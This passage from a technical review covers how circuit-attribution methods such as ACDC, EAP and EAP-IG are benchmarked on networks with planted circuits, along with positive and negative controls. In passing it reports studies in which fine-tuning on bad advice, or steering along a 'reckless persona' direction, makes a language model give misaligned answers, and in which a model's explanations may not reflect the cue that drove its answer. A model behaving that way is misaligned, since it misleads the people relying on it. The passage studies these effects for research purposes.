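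However, the planted circuits are often very simple. In eight of the 16 networks, the smallest and largest effects of ablating a circuit node are identical under both mean and zero ablation, which suggests that the circuit has only one node. The tasks are consistent with this. One task, for example, is to report whether each word has an odd or even number of letters, which a single MLP can do with a lookup table. A one-node circuit has no AND or OR gates between components, so about half of the main comparison cannot test how methods handle such gates.

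In *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits*, Evan Anders and Adrià Garriga-Alonso (2024) reviewed the tasks available at the time and concluded that some did not work as intended and others required only memorisation. They judged five tasks the most robust: the fraction task, a comparison of opening and closing brackets, a classification of tokens by frequency, and two tasks that remove repeated tokens. A designer who reuses InterpBench should report results on these five separately.

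### How realistic the networks are

Gupta and colleagues compared the first MLP's output weights in four networks for the fraction task. The KL divergence from the ordinarily trained network's weights was 6.87 for the compiled network, 0.16 for the SIIT network and 0.12 for the IIT network. By this measure, SIIT produces weights much closer to those of ordinary training than compiling does.

Gupta and colleagues also checked whether circuit discovery gives similar results on the different kinds of network. They ran ACDC at many thresholds, mean-ablated the nodes it rejected and recorded the remaining accuracy. Over five tasks, the accuracies of ordinary networks had an average correlation of 0.80 with those of SIIT networks and 0.57 with those of compiled ones. The correlation with IIT networks was 0.86, but they consider the difference between IIT and SIIT too small to interpret. For both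 checks, they trained networks with the same small architectures as Tracr's, rather than the larger ones used in the benchmark.

One check covers weights and the other covers behaviour under ACDC, but neither covers gradients. A network could therefore pass both and still have gradients that no ordinary network has. It would then be a realistic test of ACDC but not of EAP, which uses gradients, so the control would not be neutral between the two methods.

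The planted circuits also seem much easier to distinguish from the rest of the network than natural ones. Resampling a node in the planted indirect-object circuit changed the answer at least 48% of the time, while resampling a node outside it did so at most 0.1% of the time. In GPT-2 small, the same measure averaged 2.8% for heads in the published circuit and 0.9% for other heads. Part of this difference may come from errors in the published circuit. Even so, InterpBench rarely tests whether a method can rank a weak circuit member above a non-member that has a small effect.

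### The 2024 ranking

Gupta and colleagues compared ACDC, EAP, EAP-IG and two versions of subnetwork probing, one masking nodes and one masking edges. They measured each method's edge-level AUROC on each of the 16 networks. The table gives the probability that a randomly chosen ACDC score is higher than a randomly chosen score from the other method, counting ties as half.

| Method compared with ACDC | Probability that ACDC scores higher | p-value |
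|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.910 | 0.00006 |
| Subnetwork probing, node masks | 0.742 | 0.0004 |
| EAP-IG | 0.555 | 0.099 |
| Subnetwork probing, edge masks | 0.541 | 0.028 |

ACDC clearly beat EAP and node-level subnetwork probing. Earlier comparisons on circuits found by humans and a few compiled ones had not distinguished ACDC from subnetwork probing, so the larger set of known circuits added information.

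Gupta and colleagues describe EAP-IG as being as good as ACDC because the difference is not statistically significant, but 16 networks are too few to establish that two methods are equal. They also say they used a Mann-Whitney U test, which treats the two sets of scores as unpaired. With 16 networks per method, a probability of 0.541 would not be significant on that test. The published p-values instead match a paired signed-rank test. The smallest p-value that test can give for 16 networks is $2/2^{16}$, or about 0.00003, which is the value they report for EAP against edge-level subnetwork probing. On a paired test, ACDC's lead over edge-level subnetwork probing is fairly consistent across tasks but very small.

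Mueller and colleagues trained their own indirect-object network with SIIT, which took 70 hours on a single H100 processor, and found a different order:

| Method | Edge AUROC |
|---|---|
| EAP-IG, blending activations one layer at a time | 0.81 |
| Mask learning (uniform gradient sampling) | 0.74 |
| EAP | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, blending input embeddings | 0.71 |
| Random scores | 0.44 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 |

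EAP does about as well here as the usual version of EAP-IG, but it was far behind on Gupta and colleagues' networks. These results come from one network, and random scores averaged 0.44 over three trials instead of the expected 0.5, so gaps of a few hundredths mean little.

The result for exact patching is stranger because EAP, which approximates exact patching, should not do well where exact patching does worse than chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran exact patching on too few examples, and that scoring each edge separately may not predict the effect of ablating several together. Exact patching's AUROC of 0.28 means that it tended to rank circuit edges below the others, which could also happen if the evaluation ranked signed scores and many circuit edges had negative effects. Until someone finds the reason, results on this network are weak evidence about any method's rank.

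### Where the small gradients might come from

Gupta and colleagues inspected their networks by hand and found very small gradients. They suggest that training to 100% agreement may have caused them, and that this could explain why EAP and subnetwork probing did worse than ACDC, which uses no gradients.

Small gradients by themselves do not lower an AUROC. If every gradient in a network shrank by a factor of 1,000, EAP would rank the edges in the same order. EAP's ranking gets worse only if the gradients shrink by different amounts for different edges or inputs, or become so small that rounding errors matter.

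One likely contributor is the output metric. For classification tasks, Gupta and colleagues ran EAP with cross-entropy loss, the negative log of the probability of the right answer. Suppose there are two possible answers and corrupting an edge moves the logit difference from 10 to −10. The loss rises from nearly 0 to about 10. Its slope at the clean input is

$$-\frac{1}{1+e^{10}} \approx -0.000045$$

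so EAP estimates a change of 0.0009, about 11,000 times too small. EAP-IG with ten points, the number Gupta and colleagues used, gives 9.0 if the logit difference moves in step with the blended input. If the metric were the logit difference itself, EAP would be exact.

On a single input with two possible answers, this slope multiplies every edge's score by the same amount and leaves the order unchanged. Averaging over many inputs distorts the order, because the slope is about 1,000 times larger at a logit difference of 3 than at 10. EAP then ranks edges almost entirely by the few inputs on which the network is least confident. Training to perfect agreement makes this more likely, because cross-entropy keeps falling as logit differences grow, even after every answer is right. Saturated attention or MLPs inside the network could distort the order further by shrinking the gradients of some edges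 more than others.

The results for subnetwork probing fit the small-gradient explanation poorly. If mask learning failed because the gradient of its faithfulness term was too small to counter the sparsity penalty, edge masks should be affected as well as node masks, but the edge version scored almost as well as ACDC. The node version was also at a disadvantage because Gupta and colleagues converted its masks to edges with the same error-prone rule that Conmy and colleagues had used. The p-value of 0.0004 therefore supports the claim that ACDC recovers edges better than node masks do, but it is weak evidence for the small-gradient explanation.

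Linear estimates can also fail in networks that nobody trained to follow a circuit. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) trained a two-layer transformer on a bracket-matching task with five random seeds and compared attribution patching with the measured effects of mean ablation. The correlations were −0.22, −0.19, −0.63, 0.11 and 0.59. On Pythia-70M, an ordinary language model, the correlation was 0.05, and the estimates were 10 to 100 times too small. Integrated gradients reached correlations of 0.98 on Pythia-70M and more than 0.999 on the bracket-matching networks.

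These results have limits. McCann's version of integrated gradients moves one component at a time, so it equals the ablation effect by a mathematical identity, apart from the error of using 32 points. The Pythia-70M correlations rest on six layers and eight text sequences. McCann also attributes the small gradients to the network having converged to a minimum of its loss, but at such a minimum the average gradient with respect to the weights is zero, not necessarily the gradient with respect to an activation on a particular input.

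*Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026) reports that gradient attribution systematically misses important components in four-layer transformers that reverse or sort sequences, and links this to redundancy between layers. The networks' training target was only 90% accuracy, so gradient methods can fail without perfect agreement.

Plain EAP also works well on some ordinary models. Using the logit difference as their metric, Mueller and colleagues scored how far circuits of different sizes depart from the full model's behaviour, where 0 is the best score. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, EAP and EAP-IG both scored 0.03, compared with 0.75 for random circuits. On the same task in Qwen-2.5 0.5B, EAP scored 0.15 and EAP-IG scored 0.02.

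It is not yet clear whether SIIT makes gradients unusually small. Testing this directly would take little extra work, because Gupta and colleagues already trained ordinary networks on the same tasks for their realism checks. Comparing gradients in those networks and the SIIT networks, with the same architecture and metric and at similar confidence, would show how much of EAP's difficulty comes from planting the circuit.

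### Training and testing with the same intervention

The strictness loss trains the effect of resampling an unused node towards zero. ACDC uses the measured effect of resampling to select which edges to drop. The training therefore removes the kind of small effect that could mislead ACDC, at least for interventions on whole nodes.

The strictness loss helps EAP less than it helps exact patching, because it compares outputs at activations that come from real inputs and does not constrain the slope there. An unused node can therefore have no effect under resampling but a non-zero gradient, and EAP will give it a non-zero score. EAP can also underrate a circuit node, because the node's slope can be close to zero even though its resampling effect must match the program's. Neither problem affects exact patching, and resampling methods would keep this advantage even if SIIT networks had gradients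 of ordinary size.

Mean ablation provides a partly independent check. When Gupta and colleagues mean-ablated nodes one at a time, unused nodes again had almost no effect, but the circuit nodes' effects shrank, in one network from 100% of outputs to 22%. The labels for which nodes belong to the circuit therefore hold under mean ablation, but labels based on effect size would not.

Under zero ablation, unused nodes had no measurable effect in eight of the 16 networks and some effect in the other eight. All five tasks that Anders and Garriga-Alonso considered robust are in the second group. The networks whose labels remain correct under zero ablation mostly have the simplest circuits, so a designer who kept only these would lose the most useful tests.

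The original strictness loss resamples only one unused node at a time, so ablating many together is a harder test. In the network that repeats each token in sequence, mean-ablating any single unused node changed nothing, but mean-ablating all of them left accuracy at only 64%. In the network that abbreviates tokens, ablating all of them left it at 74%. Gupta and colleagues point out that replacing many activations at once can push a network outside its usual range, and that this also happens in ordinary networks. But ACDC's later decisions depend on the joint effect of all the edges it has already removed, which the training did not directly control.

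### The worst-case argument

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are very small and each perform only one task, so results may not carry over to large models. They still see InterpBench as a worst-case analysis, because a method that cannot find the right circuit in these networks will not give faithful results in state-of-the-art language models.

In this argument, InterpBench serves as an easy test that any good method should pass, which is reasonable for difficulties that small and large networks share. For example, if a method cannot tell an active circuit head from an unused head in a four-head layer, there is little reason to trust it in a model with thousands of heads.

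The argument fails for any difficulty that the training creates. If SIIT produces unusually small gradients, EAP can fail on InterpBench and still work on ordinary models, and its success on GPT-2 small is some evidence that this happens. The failure then counts against EAP only on networks with similar gradients. Good results are also limited evidence, because ACDC may benefit from the match between its intervention and the one used in training. A low score on InterpBench is a reason to look for the cause, and it should count against a method in general only if that cause also occurs in ordinary networks.

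### Several circuits in one network

An ordinary language model performs many tasks, and the components for one task stay active when the model performs another. Anders and Garriga-Alonso tried to reproduce this by training one transformer to follow several planted circuits that share MLPs. They hoped the shared MLPs would develop polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things.

They designed four tasks: checking whether brackets balance, checking whether there are more opening than closing brackets, removing consecutive duplicates, and removing every token that has appeared before. They first trained a separate transformer to implement each circuit, to confirm that heads and MLPs could learn its steps. To combine the circuits, they put a token at the start of each input to identify the task and reserved an unused attention head to read it. The combined program runs all the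 individual programs and selects the answer for the identified task. SIIT then trains the network to follow this combined program. The circuits can share MLPs but not attention heads.

When activations are swapped between tasks, changing the task token can leave the input with tokens that do not exist in the new task. Anders and Garriga-Alonso replaced these with random tokens from the new task's vocabulary. They also used only tasks in which the network predicts a category at every token and is trained with cross-entropy, because this is closer to how real language models work. This limited which existing benchmark tasks they could reuse.

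This design has a clear advantage over one circuit per network for testing attribution methods, because it can expose a method that simply reports active components. A head that belongs only to the bracket circuit can be active while the network removes duplicates, yet it should not affect that answer, so such a method would wrongly include it. But training still pushes the head's effect towards zero, so the design does not supply components outside the circuit that have small real effects. Labels for whole nodes also cannot show whether a method found the part of a shared MLP that serves the right task. That would take labels for neurons or directions within the MLP, which this training does not determine.

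Anders and Garriga-Alonso did not have time to check whether the shared MLPs had become polysemantic. They also noted that if a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into simpler features, does not find the expected features in these networks, the fault could lie in the autoencoder or in how the circuit was planted. The same doubt applies to attribution methods unless the designer has checked the circuit by other means.

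### Changes to the training procedure

Anders and Garriga-Alonso also changed SIIT's strictness loss. The original loss resamples one unused node at a time, and they suspected that the other unused nodes could learn to compensate. Their version selects each unused node with a probability of 50% and resamples all the selected nodes together. In the $3x + 2$ example, this sometimes resamples $B$ alone, which reveals its effect, and sometimes $B$ and $C$ together, which does not because the two still cancel. Always resampling every unused node would therefore miss the cancellation.

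They also replaced the three separate weight updates with one update on the sum of the losses. This had worked badly before, but it succeeded once they made the influence of past gradients decay faster in the optimiser. They lowered the learning rate during training instead of keeping it fixed. Gupta and colleagues used slight variations of these changes for the 69 later networks and found training more stable.

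Some of the later networks also have slightly less than perfect agreement. The network that counts how often each token occurs, for example, reached 99.6% on the strict measure. Such a small difference is weak evidence about gradients, because agreement measures only whether the answer is right, not how confident the network is. The 2024 ranking includes none of these 69 networks, so it cannot show whether the new procedure helps EAP.

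Stopping training much earlier might produce larger gradients, but it would weaken the labels. If strict agreement is 95%, resampling an unused node still changes 5% of answers on average, so a method that reports the node is not entirely wrong. Results early in training are also unstable. When Gupta and colleagues trained networks on seven tasks for 20 passes through the data with ten random seeds, both agreement measures had average standard deviations of 8 to 9 percentage points.

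A designer could instead try to limit the network's confidence, for example by training it to give the right answer a probability of 90% rather than 100%. Running EAP with the logit difference avoids saturation of the output without retraining. Neither change would prevent saturation inside the network.

The designer could also vary the type of intervention. The revised procedure varies how many nodes it resamples at once, but it still takes their replacement values from other inputs. Adding mean ablation to the strictness loss would support labels for both resampling and mean ablation. Adding zero ablation would discourage unused nodes from supplying constants, but it could also make the networks less realistic, since ordinary networks often rely on such constants. An intervention used in training is no longer an independent check, so the designer should leave at least one out.

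### What to measure in a trained control

Agreement of 100% shows that a network passes the interventions used in training. A designer needs further measurements before using the network to compare methods:

| Measurement | Result that should cause concern |
|---|---|
| Gradient norm at each node's input, for every output metric in the comparison | Much smaller than in an ordinary network with the same architecture and task |
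| EAP score divided by exact patching effect, for each circuit edge | Ratios that differ widely between edges |
| Effect of mean-ablating and zero-ablating each unused node | Large changes in the output |
| Effect of resampling random groups of unused nodes | Changes that single nodes do not produce |
| AUROC of exact patching under the intervention used in training | Close to or below the score of random rankings |

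The ordinary network in the first row should have similar accuracy and confidence, because confidence alone can shrink the gradient of cross-entropy. Measuring gradients at several points during training would show whether they collapse only as agreement approaches 100%. The ratios in the second row distinguish a harmless loss of scale from a real distortion. If EAP underestimates every circuit edge by about the same factor, its ranking can still be right, but if it underestimates one edge by a factor of 2 and another by a factor of 10,000, the second may fall below edges outside the circuit.

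For the ablation tests, the designer should report the largest effects as well as the averages, since an average over many inert nodes can obscure a large effect from one node labelled unused. An effect under zero ablation does not invalidate labels defined for resampling ablation.

Designers can use the ordinary networks to set an acceptable range for these measurements before running any attribution method. They should not use the measurements to select networks that suit EAP. If ordinary networks on the same task also have small gradients, the planted network should keep its small gradients.

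## Signals inserted into trained models, and controls with nothing to find

Building a network around a planted circuit is slow, and the result can differ from an ordinary network in ways that affect the comparison. A designer can instead add one signal of known size to an ordinary trained model. This control tests whether a method finds the added signal, but not whether its full answer is right, because the rest of the circuit is unknown. Negative controls contain nothing the method should report, so they show how often it produces false positives.

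### Checking an instrument before trusting a null result

When a method scores an edge near zero, either the edge does nothing or the method is too insensitive to detect its effect. Planted signals can distinguish these cases. A good example from outside circuit discovery is *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026), a study of why training a language model on a narrow set of bad advice makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. In part of the work, Nadaf examined whether the behaviour of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct is unusually insensitive to changes along the weight directions through which this training changes the model.

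Nadaf moved the weights a distance $\varepsilon$ along a direction and measured the KL divergence between the changed model's predictions and the original's. Near the original weights, the divergence grows as

$$L(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\beta}$$

An exponent $\beta$ of 2 is the ordinary case, and a larger exponent means that the model is unusually insensitive in that direction. Nadaf measured the divergence at five distances from 0.25 to 4 and estimated $\beta$ as the slope of its logarithm against the logarithm of $\varepsilon$. The answer was 2.001, which suggests that the direction is ordinary. But an estimator that returned 2 for every direction would have given the same answer, so Nadaf also ran four checks:

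| Check | Runs the model? | Result | Fault it would reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial curve with an exponent of 2 | No | 2.00 | The fit gets ordinary curves wrong |
| Artificial curve with an exponent of 4 | No | 4.00 | The fit cannot return more than 2 |
| Random directions of the same form | Yes | 2.002 | The full measurement distorts ordinary directions |
| Divergence at twice the distance, divided by divergence at the original distance | Yes | Near 4 | The distances are too small or too large |

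Nadaf set the acceptance limits beforehand, requiring a value above 3 for the fourth-power curve and between 1.6 and 2.4 for the random directions. Nadaf excluded divergences below $10^{-8}$ from the fit, because numerical noise dominates there, and reported a direction as unreadable if fewer than three points remained. Attribution methods usually lack this option and score every edge, even when the effect is too small to measure.

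The artificial curves test only the fitting step. As Nadaf acknowledges, they do not show that the full measurement would find an insensitive direction if the model had one. Showing this would require a direction in the model that is already known to be insensitive.

A second instrument in the same work estimates how much of the space around the original weights leaves behaviour nearly unchanged, on a scale where 4 is ordinary and 0 is completely insensitive. It returned nearly zero for everything, so Nadaf did not interpret its absolute values. The directions of interest scored 0.00057, and random directions scored 0.000057, even closer to zero. Without the random directions as a control, the first score would have looked like strong evidence of insensitivity.

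### Varying the strength of a signal inside the model

Nadaf also inserted a signal into the model itself. Nadaf used the untouched model to extract a direction that separates a reckless speaker from a cautious one, then added it to the activations at three layers. A dose of 0.3 means the added vector was 30% as long as a typical activation at that layer. A second language model judged the answers, counting one as misaligned only if it was also coherent.

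| Dose | Misaligned answers | Coherent answers | Misaligned answers with a random vector of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.0% | 100% | 0.0% |
| 0.15 | 0.3% | 100% | 0.0% |
| 0.20 | 5.6% | 100% | 0.0% |
| 0.25 | 19.8% | 100% | 0.0% |
| 0.30 | 45.4% | 98.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.50 | 5.4% | 4.7% | 1.6% |

Testing only a dose of 0.10 would suggest that the direction does nothing. At 0.50, the model mostly stopped producing coherent text, so the effect would look weak if this were the only dose tested, even though 87.4% of the few coherent answers were misaligned. Nadaf had therefore decided in advance to limit the main analysis to doses up to 0.3.

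### Inserting a graded signal into a computation graph

These experiments measure how a model responds to a signal. A control for circuit attribution must also measure whether each method finds the edge that carries it. One way to build such a control is to add a new node to the computation graph, with a single edge to an existing node $v$. The new node outputs

$$\alpha\, s\, c\, d$$

where $\alpha$ is the dose, $s$ is the typical length of $v$'s input, $d$ is a direction of length 1, and $c$ is 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupt one. The designer knows that the new edge carries the signal, while everything after it is an ordinary trained network with its own curvature, backup heads and small effects. The procedure could run as follows:

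1. Give the scoring code a made-up list of edge scores with a known ranking. Like Nadaf's artificial curves, this tests the code but not the attribution method.
2. Choose many receiving nodes at random, from every layer and of every type, before running any method.
3. Insert the signal at several doses, including zero, where no method should report the edge.
4. Measure how much switching the signal off changes the output, and check that the model still performs normally on other inputs.
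5. For each method and dose, record how often the new edge appears among the highest-scoring edges.

The choice of $d$ can bias the result. A random direction may have no effect on $v$'s output, in which case omitting the edge is correct. The direction with the steepest gradient would guarantee an effect for small doses, but choosing it would also select the signals that EAP detects most easily. A more neutral choice is the difference between $v$'s inputs on two natural prompts with different answers. Nadaf found the reckless direction in a similar way, by running the model on the same response under two descriptions of the speaker.

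The designer must also define $c$ for the blended inputs that EAP-IG uses. If $c$ rises steadily from 0 to 1 along the path, the signal changes gradually across these inputs. If $c$ jumps near one end, most of them contain either the full signal or none of it. The result of exact patching is the same in both cases.

The output metric affects how quickly a signal fades as the dose falls. For small doses, halving the dose roughly halves the change in logit difference but cuts the KL divergence to about a quarter. A method that uses KL divergence can therefore have a much weaker signal to detect than one that uses the logit difference. The designer should use the same metric for all methods, or report the effect of each dose under both metrics.

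In GPT-2 small, the highest-scoring 1% is about 325 edges, and a random ranking would place the new edge among them 1% of the time. If a method finds signals of a given strength 80% of the time, it has a 0.8% chance of missing all three of three independently placed such signals. Even a few misses on strong signals are therefore informative.

The pattern of misses across doses also helps explain why a method misses a signal. A method that finds strong signals but misses weak ones probably lacks sensitivity. One that misses a signal at every dose, even though switching the signal off clearly changes the output, may be unable to detect that kind of signal at all. EAP behaves this way when the response is flat at the clean input. At very small doses, EAP and exact patching give nearly the same results, because almost any smooth response is close to a straight line over a short distance. Designers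 should therefore report results for the full range of doses.

### Hand-set weights in AttributionLab

Input attribution is an older problem than circuit attribution. Its methods score parts of an input, such as the pixels of an image, instead of parts of a network. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) tested these methods on networks whose weights they set by hand, using images they designed.

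Knowing the training data does not guarantee knowing what a network computes. One experiment used images designed with relevant objects at the centre and at the edge. A network trained on these images reached 100% accuracy while using only the objects at the edge, so a ground-truth label that included the central objects would have been wrong for that network. Similarly, a trained transformer may not perform a step that its task seems to require.

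Their main hand-set network outputs the most common colour among several patches in an image. It counts the pixels of each colour, so every pixel of a colour counts equally towards that colour, and pixels of other colours count against it. They scored the attribution methods with F1, which combines the share of the attribution that falls on relevant pixels with the share of relevant pixels it covers. They set the pass mark at 0.5.

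Integrated gradients passed when its path started from the true background colour, RGB (20, 20, 20), but failed when it started from black, a common default. A method that covers pixels and measures the change in output also needed the right background. The corrupt input plays the same role for circuits. If one method gets a carefully chosen corrupt input and another gets a default, the comparison would mostly measure the effect of that choice.

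Zhang and colleagues then made the network respond unpredictably to unfamiliar inputs, as trained networks often do. They added channels that switch on for any colour the network was not designed to recognise and that have random connections to the rest of the network. They ranked the attribution methods with three common scores that change pixels and watch the output, and compared these rankings with the ranking from the known answer:

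| Score | Correlation with the true ranking, original network | With unpredictable responses |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.81 | 0.65 |

The insertion score became almost useless for ranking the methods, because a large change in output could come from an unfamiliar colour rather than an important pixel. Signals inserted into a transformer can cause the same problem if they push activations outside their usual range.

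Hand-set weights also create a problem for integrated gradients. The network's detector for the colour (255, 127, 0) responds fully to that exact colour and not at all if any of the three values is off by 1. On a straight path from black to this colour, the detector stays at zero until the last 0.3%. The integrated gradients score therefore depends on whether one of the method's sample points falls in that short stretch. A planted sharp threshold creates the same problem for EAP-IG.

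Zhang and colleagues accept that their networks do not fully resemble trained ones. They treat a failure as evidence that a method is unreliable on some networks of that type, but they do not treat a pass as evidence that it is reliable on all of them.

### Matched positive controls in the melanoma study

A positive control can also be a trained model whose target is known, even if its internal mechanism is not. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, used such controls to test explanations of image classifiers that detect melanoma, a skin cancer. Their own method, which they call an audit, uses an image generator to increase one clinical feature at a time, such as pigmentation, and measures how the classifier's output changes. They trained each control classifier to detect a single feature, then checked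 whether the audit identified that feature.

Their first control for a feature called blue-whitish veil failed. They had grouped images into quartiles by an automatic veil score, but the feature was so rare that the high and low groups differed by only 0.33 standard deviations for veil, compared with 1.22 for vascular structures and 1.12 for pigment network. A classifier could therefore learn to separate the two groups without using veil. The audit found strong responses to vascular structures and pigmentation but a weak response to veil, which counted as a failure under the rule the team had set in advance.

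A competing method called TCAV, which looks for directions in a network's activations that correspond to human concepts, passed the same test. Its example images for the concept "veil" came from the same automatic scores as the control's labels, so it passed by reproducing their errors. The method that failed this faulty control had described the classifier more accurately than TCAV did.

For the next controls, Rahman and colleagues paired each image that scored high on the target feature with one that scored low on it but was similar on the other six. The pairs differed by at least 2.14 standard deviations in the target and by at most 0.158 in any other feature. The audit identified the target in all 16 matched controls, and TCAV identified it in 11.

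The automatic scores behind these labels had also been used to train the image generator, and a shared error could still have helped the audit, so the team built 12 more controls with labels from a second model. These controls covered three features, and the audit passed all 12. The fourth feature had only 37 matched pairs, below the minimum of 50 the team had set, so they counted it as not passed.

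A third method, observational attribution, predicts a classifier's output from feature scores on real images and treats the feature with the largest coefficient as the most important. It also identified all 12 targets in the second set, but Rahman and colleagues call this test circular because the feature scores came from the second model, which had also defined the labels of those controls. The equivalent for circuits would be to choose planted edges by their EAP-IG scores and then report that EAP-IG finds them.

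Observational attribution also identified the targets of the first 16 matched controls. This result is not circular, because the labels came from the other model, but it is weak evidence. The method's main weakness is that it confuses features that tend to occur together, and matching removes most of that overlap. A circuit control can be too easy in the same way if only the planted edge carries the planted variable, because a method that only detects activity related to the variable will find that edge. A decoy edge that carries the same variable to a node that does not use it would make the test harder.

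The four controls for each feature shared the same image pairs and differed only in random seed or architecture, so Rahman and colleagues count each feature as one unit of evidence. Likewise, inserting one signal and running a method with ten seeds tests only one signal.

### Randomised weights

The best-known negative control for attribution comes from Julius Adebayo and colleagues' *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). Saliency maps show which pixels an attribution method rates as important. Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's trained weights with random ones and checked whether the maps changed. Some maps barely changed, so they could not have depended much on what the network had learned. Conmy and colleagues' tests on reset networks apply a similar idea to circuits.

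Passing this test is a weak requirement, because a method that scores every edge at random passes easily. Alexander Binder and colleagues (2023) showed that uninformative maps can do very well on it. They also found that randomising a network's later layers preserves much of the structure in earlier activations, so channels with large activations tend to remain influential. Even a good map should therefore change only partly when those layers are randomised.

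The same is true of EAP. Randomising later layers changes the gradient in its score but not the outputs of earlier nodes, so edges from nodes whose outputs differ greatly between clean and corrupted inputs will still tend to score highly. Some similarity between the scores before and after randomisation is therefore not a fault. A designer could judge how much is acceptable by correlating the scores with the size of these output differences alone.

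### Permuted labels and mismatched donors

Another negative control is a network trained on the usual inputs with their answers shuffled. It goes through ordinary training but does not learn the intended task. In the first such classifier that Rahman and colleagues trained, the audit's false effects looked small because the classifier's output hardly varied for any image. The largest effect was 2.3% of the typical value for melanoma classifiers, well below the team's 25% limit for false effects. After they divided each classifier's effects by the normal variation in its output, the figure rose to 47%.

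They then trained 17 more shuffled-label classifiers, making 18. The rule they had used to accept positive controls would have accepted four of the 18 as pigmentation detectors and one as a pigment-network detector. Their significance test also showed a positive effect in 13% of cases, because it treated each generated image as independent evidence even though the conclusion was about classifiers.

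A different measure, which subtracted the largest effect of any other feature from the target's effect and divided by the normal variation in output, worked better. For three features, it separated 23 of the 24 matched controls from every shuffled-label classifier. However, it failed for the fourth feature, and the researchers chose it after seeing the earlier results. The number of null networks also limits how small a p-value the test can produce. With 18, the minimum is 1/19, or 0.053, and reaching 0.01 requires at least 99.

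Shuffling labels can also test a fitting procedure. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, asked whether a language model's explanation of its answer uses the information that caused the answer. The prompts contained a cue, a sentence in which an expert recommends a wrong option. In the three main models, the cue raised the rate of that answer by 64 to 68 percentage points. Eftekharizadeh then looked for a direction in the activations that represents which option the cue named, and measured how much removing that direction changed the explanation.

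In Llama-3.2-3B, the fitted direction had a small but clear effect, 0.28% as large as that of changing the cue. In all three runs, the effect exceeded that of random directions drawn to match the usual spread of activations. But when Eftekharizadeh scrambled the cue labels and fitted a direction in the same way, it reproduced 61–76% of the effect. Most of the effect therefore did not depend on which option the cue named. A similar null for mask learning would train the mask on shuffled answers, since comparison with a random set of edges cannot show what the optimisation achieves by itself.

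Patching methods also need a null control for the replacement activations. Eftekharizadeh copied activations from the run that produced the answer into the run that explained it. This moved the output by 0.194, on a scale where changing the cue moves it by 1. Activations from a run with a different cue moved it by 0.189, so almost none of the effect depended on the cue. The effect arose because the two runs had their tokens in different positions. The designer of a planted circuit can check for this by patching in activations from an input on which the planted variable has the same value, since any resulting effect does not come from that variable.

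### Random edge sets

Researchers often compare a circuit with a random set of components of the same size. Li and Subramani drew their random sets from outside the circuit and matched the numbers of attention heads and MLPs. Zeroing the circuit's components usually reduced accuracy more than zeroing the random set. But zeroing a different task's circuit often reduced accuracy almost as much as zeroing the task's own, with an average difference of only 0.7 percentage points for EAP-IG circuits. Circuits for other tasks are therefore a more demanding comparison than random sets.

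Matching only the number of edges makes the comparison easier still. In GPT-2 small, 5,340 edges lead into the last layer and only 49 into the first, and 96% of all edges end at an attention head. A random draw therefore consists mostly of edges into attention heads in later layers. If the circuit contains several edges into early MLPs, the random set is a poor control for them. A better null replaces each circuit edge with one that starts and ends in the same layers and connects the same types of component. For edges into attention heads, it should also match whether the edge supplies the query, key or value.

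Exact matching is not always possible. More than 93% of the components in Li and Subramani's EAP-IG circuits for the two Gemma-2 models were MLPs. If a model has 26 MLPs and the circuit contains more than 13 of them, too few remain outside it to form a matched set.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) shows that circuit size can distort a comparison even when the null is matched for size. Mahale ran circuit discovery on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small with many combinations of reasonable settings, then converted each of the 7,561 circuits into a short claim about the model, such as that the behaviour depends on a few components in late layers. The flip rate is the probability that two circuits lead to different claims.

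The discovered circuits had a flip rate of 0.7316, compared with 0.6774 for random edge sets of the same sizes, so they appeared less consistent than chance. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size with one another, the discovered circuits had the lower flip rate, at 0.2746 compared with 0.4230 for random ones. A random set of 1,000 or more edges touches every head and MLP, so it always leads to the same claim.

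| Edges in circuit | Number of circuits | Flip rate, discovered | Flip rate, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 0.454 | 0.733 |
| 100 | 242 | 0.579 | 0.658 |
| 500 | 236 | 0.426 | 0.142 |
| 1,000 | 380 | 0.513 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0 | 0 |

The equal-size average can also mislead. About 53% of its pairs are 10-edge circuits, and another 36% are 10,000-edge circuits, for which both rates are zero. Discovered circuits are more consistent than random sets up to 200 edges but less consistent from 500 to 2,000. A single average does not show that the null is informative only for small circuits.

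Matching these random sets by layer would not help. The claims are partly about which layers matter, and a layer-matched null would use the same layers as the discovered circuits by construction. A designer should match the properties that could produce a misleading result, but not the property being tested.

### Nulls that receive a smaller intervention

A null can match a circuit in size, layer and type and still be an unfair comparison if the values on its edges change by different amounts between the clean and corrupt inputs. Suppose the value on a circuit edge changes by 2, while the value on its matched control edge changes by 0.1. If the output responds to both with a slope of 0.5, patching the circuit edge changes the output by 1 and patching the control edge changes it by 0.05. The circuit edge appears 20 times more important, although the output is equally sensitive to both.

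Nadaf removed the persona directions from the activations throughout harmful fine-tuning, which reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Removing the same number of random directions left them at 27.5%. But four random directions out of 5,120 carry only about 0.08% of the squared size of an activation, far less than the persona directions carried. Nadaf acknowledges that the comparison therefore doesn't show whether these particular directions matter or whether removing any heavily used directions would have had a similar effect. Nadaf also drew the random directions only once, so the three training runs do not show how much the result varies between draws.

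Interventions along equally long directions can still change the activations by different amounts, because activations extend further along some directions than others. Eftekharizadeh therefore measured how much each intervention changed the activations. In the one test that met the study's criterion for a specific effect, on Llama-3.2-1B, the cue direction received about three times as large a change as the scrambled-label null and 12 times as large a change as the random direction. In another comparison, the random null received 1.9 times as large a change as the cue direction, so unequal interventions can favour either the cue or the control.

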